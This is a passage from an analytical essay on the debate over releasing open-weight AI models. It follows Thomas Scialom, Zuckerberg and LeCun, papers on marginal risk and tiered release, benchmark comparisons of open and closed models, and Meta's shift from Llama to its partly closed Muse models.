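Scialom called language models "not yet" too dangerous to publish, accepting that a later one might be. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, also thought the models of the day arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers, but they wanted developers to keep some future models closed. Scialom was also more cautious than the two best-known advocates of openness at his company, Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun.

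### Zuckerberg and LeCun

Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared Llama to Linux, which had overtaken the closed versions of Unix, and argued that open models would be safer than closed ones. One reason he gave was that if everyone has models of the same generation, governments and large companies can keep criminals in check because they have the computing power to run those models on a far bigger scale. He said Meta already protected its social networks this way.

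This is a good argument about fraud, where the defender mainly has to examine many messages quickly. It is weaker where computing power doesn't stop the attack. In a biological attack, for example, a government with a thousand copies of a model would still have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, since spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. That may be true of an intelligence service, but most criminals could get the weights only if Meta published them.

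Scialom, who thought openness brought bigger risks, did not make this argument. He and Zuckerberg were closer on whether Meta should at some point stop releasing its models openly. In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities were different in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. Neither man said how Meta would recognise such a model.

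LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him as saying that open platforms have overwhelming benefits for "progress, safety, economic development, and cultural diversity". His most distinctive argument is about culture. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he doesn't want a few companies on the American west coast to control them all. With open models, other countries and communities can build their own.

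Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of this kind of independence. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code. But neither project depends on the weights of the world's strongest model, so a rule that covered only the most capable models would not affect either. LeCun could answer that most people will pick the best assistant they can get, so open models must be nearly as good as closed ones to affect what the public hears.

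LeCun also regarded large language models as a poor route to human-level intelligence, so he had little reason to worry about the next one. Scialom could not rely on that view. He told Latent Space that he "will not bet against scaling", the practice of improving models by training them with more computing power and data. Someone who expects scaling to keep working should also expect "not yet" to stop being true sooner.

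### The case for holding back the strongest models

Seger and her co-authors accepted that open-sourcing had done far more good than harm for software and for most AI. They were concerned about models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks, and about harms as serious as a biological attack or the disruption of essential services. They expected openness to help attackers more than defenders as models improved. Besides warning that safeguards can be removed and that a release can't be undone, they argued that attackers would learn of weaknesses they could not easily have found otherwise, while defenders would need a lot of time and money to study and fix them.

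Seger and colleagues therefore recommended assessing the risks of any highly capable model before its release, including what people could turn it into by fine-tuning. Developers would keep the riskiest models closed "at least initially", and might open them later if society became better prepared. Scialom had also warned against rushing to publish an AGI, but he left the decision to the developer. Seger and colleagues wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes were high enough, for instance through licences or fines.

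They also proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, or letting the public take part in decisions about how AI is developed and used. Public involvement may not prevent control by a few people, because a company can consult the public and then ignore it, whereas someone with a copy of the weights needs no further permission. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom CSET also quotes, suspected that some large companies wanted licences to avoid competing with open models. Even if he was right about their motives, a licence might still prevent a disaster, but it could also protect the companies that already lead.

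In practice, a developer achieves little by holding back a model if another publishes a similar one a few months later, so it is important to ask what each release adds.

### Marginal risk, monitoring and tiers

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information make possible. Under their framework, an analyst names a specific threat, assesses how serious it is without open models and how well current defences handle it, and then looks for evidence of what open models change and how easily the defences could adapt. When they applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had left out part of the comparison. For example, a study may show that a model gives correct information about a pathogen without checking whether a search engine does the same.

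The test is fair to a single release, but a series of releases can each pass it while the total danger grows. Once one company has published a model that helps hackers slightly, the next can publish one that helps slightly more and point out that the difference is small. Scialom's own standard, whether a model is too dangerous to publish at all, avoids this problem.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the debate had become less polarised by July 2024, and more large AI companies were opening some models while keeping others closed. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) had already recommended that governments support open models and fund work to monitor their risks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar conclusion on 30 July 2024, a week after the release of Llama 3.1. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting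 open weights or to rule out ever doing so, and advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

The NTIA's position is the closest of these to Scialom's. Both favoured release for the time being and expected that rules might be needed later. However, the NTIA wanted officials to watch for signs that rules were needed, while Scialom described a judgment that Meta made for itself. Watching is also a limited safeguard, because officials who discover a danger by studying a published model can restrict only later models.

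*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes requiring developers to show that a model is safe enough before opening it. Anyone could download most models. Those above a safety threshold that still had scientific value would go only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data, or into a sandbox where researchers could work with them without handling the weights. The paper accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

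They wanted common standards because companies currently set their own. In May 2025 Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Six days later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which Özcan and colleagues described as more capable than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI puts Opus 4 slightly ahead on its own index, by 143.4 points to 142.2, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Neither ranking measures skill with pathogens, but the two models had roughly equal general ability and were released under very different precautions.

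Tiered release would have set a limit on openness, which Scialom's position lacked, but it would also have given the body that sets the thresholds some of the power he didn't want a few people to have.

### Meta's motives and Scialom's job

When Latent Space asked Scialom how Meta chose what to work on, he said, "Mark wants to be number one there". He added that Meta had to balance research against its products' needs, and that an AGI, if Meta built one, would fit into those products easily enough.

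Zuckerberg's letter better explains why Meta gave the weights away. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He also wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. But Meta now sells access to its Muse models, and LLM Reference, a website that tracks models, lists Muse Spark 1.2 at $1.25 per million input tokens.

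The Latent Space interview came out on the day of the Llama 3.1 release, and an employee helping to launch a product is unlikely to say that his company should have kept it private. His support for the release therefore doesn't show what he would have decided if the choice had been his. He is more credible about events he took part in, such as the decision to hold back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, and when he concedes points that don't help Meta, such as how easily users can retrain an open model. His arguments may still be sound, but his position at Meta doesn't strengthen them.

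### Did open models catch up?

Scialom's claims about how good Llama 3.1 was can be checked. He told Latent Space that the 405-billion-parameter version was the first open model comparable to GPT-4, and that perhaps only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still outperformed it. He said it was "not yet the number one" but that the gap was shrinking.

Meta's published results support his view. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 51.1%, ahead of GPT-4 at 41.4% but behind GPT-4o at 53.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.4%. In competition mathematics it scored 73.8%, between Claude's 71.1% and GPT-4o's 76.6%. Scialom also warned against trusting a single ranking. An earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had matched GPT-4 in a public contest where people vote on anonymous answers, although he thought it was clearly worse at code and reasoning.

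In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models from different years on a common index. For each open model, he counted how many days before its release a publicly available closed model had first matched or exceeded its score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, counting from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. No closed model had reached Llama's level before that date, but GPT-4o may have scored higher than Llama.

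Open models have stayed close since, but they have not taken the lead. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026, a slightly shorter lag than Llama 3.1's. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the index, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

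Other measurements give a longer delay. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, and the questions sometimes end up in its training data by accident, so indexes that rely on such tests may make open models look better than they are. Companies may also have stronger closed models that they haven't released.

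Scialom was right that an open model could compete near the top, but Meta no longer makes the best ones. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed the key open-weight releases since 2023. Of the ten he listed from January 2025 to August 2026, nine came from Chinese companies and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss, so Llama 4 was not among them. On Raschka's index, the best American open model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the best closed models.

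This also weakens the argument for restraint, because if Meta or Amazon withholds a model today, people can soon download something similar from Moonshot. An American rule against open release would delay access by months at most unless Chinese developers followed a similar rule.

### Meta's policy after Llama 4

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, and the model disappointed many users. Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta released no assessment of the model under its own safety framework. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Scialom's conditional support for openness had always allowed for such caution. But Meta was also rebuilding its AI teams after a weak release, so safety may not have been the only reason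 for the caution.

The first Muse model, Muse Spark, was closed. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of the first open one, Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a personal computer. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without the 700-million-user limit in Llama's. Meta's terms have therefore become more generous, but they apply to a much smaller model than the largest Llama 3.1.

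Meta made Glimmer by distilling a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Scialom had described a similar method in 2024, when his team used the 405-billion-parameter Llama to improve the smaller versions, but Meta published that larger model too. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta promised in August 2026 to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, but LLM Reference still listed them as unreleased late that month.

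In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models. It offered Muse Wonder through its API and its programming tool, Muse Code, and Muse Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Meta's practice now looks a little like tiered release, with a small model available to everyone and the strongest ones kept on its own machines. However, Özcan and colleagues wanted a model's tier to depend on demonstrated safety, and Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best models for paying customers.

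Zuckerberg's public argument has changed less than his company's releases. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reported that Zuckerberg published an essay alongside Glimmer warning against control of superintelligence by a few people, companies or governments, or by "AI itself". He wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed". If broad distribution means letting billions of people use a model, an API can provide it. But Scialom worried in 2023 about who controls the model, and API customers have no more control over Muse Wonder than over ChatGPT.

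Scialom gave his four interviews before Zuckerberg's July 2025 statement, so they don't show whether he agreed with the change. He could defend it without contradicting himself if he thought the strongest Muse models were too dangerous to publish. If Meta closed them mainly to earn money or protect a lead, it would be doing what he had criticised other companies for in 2023.
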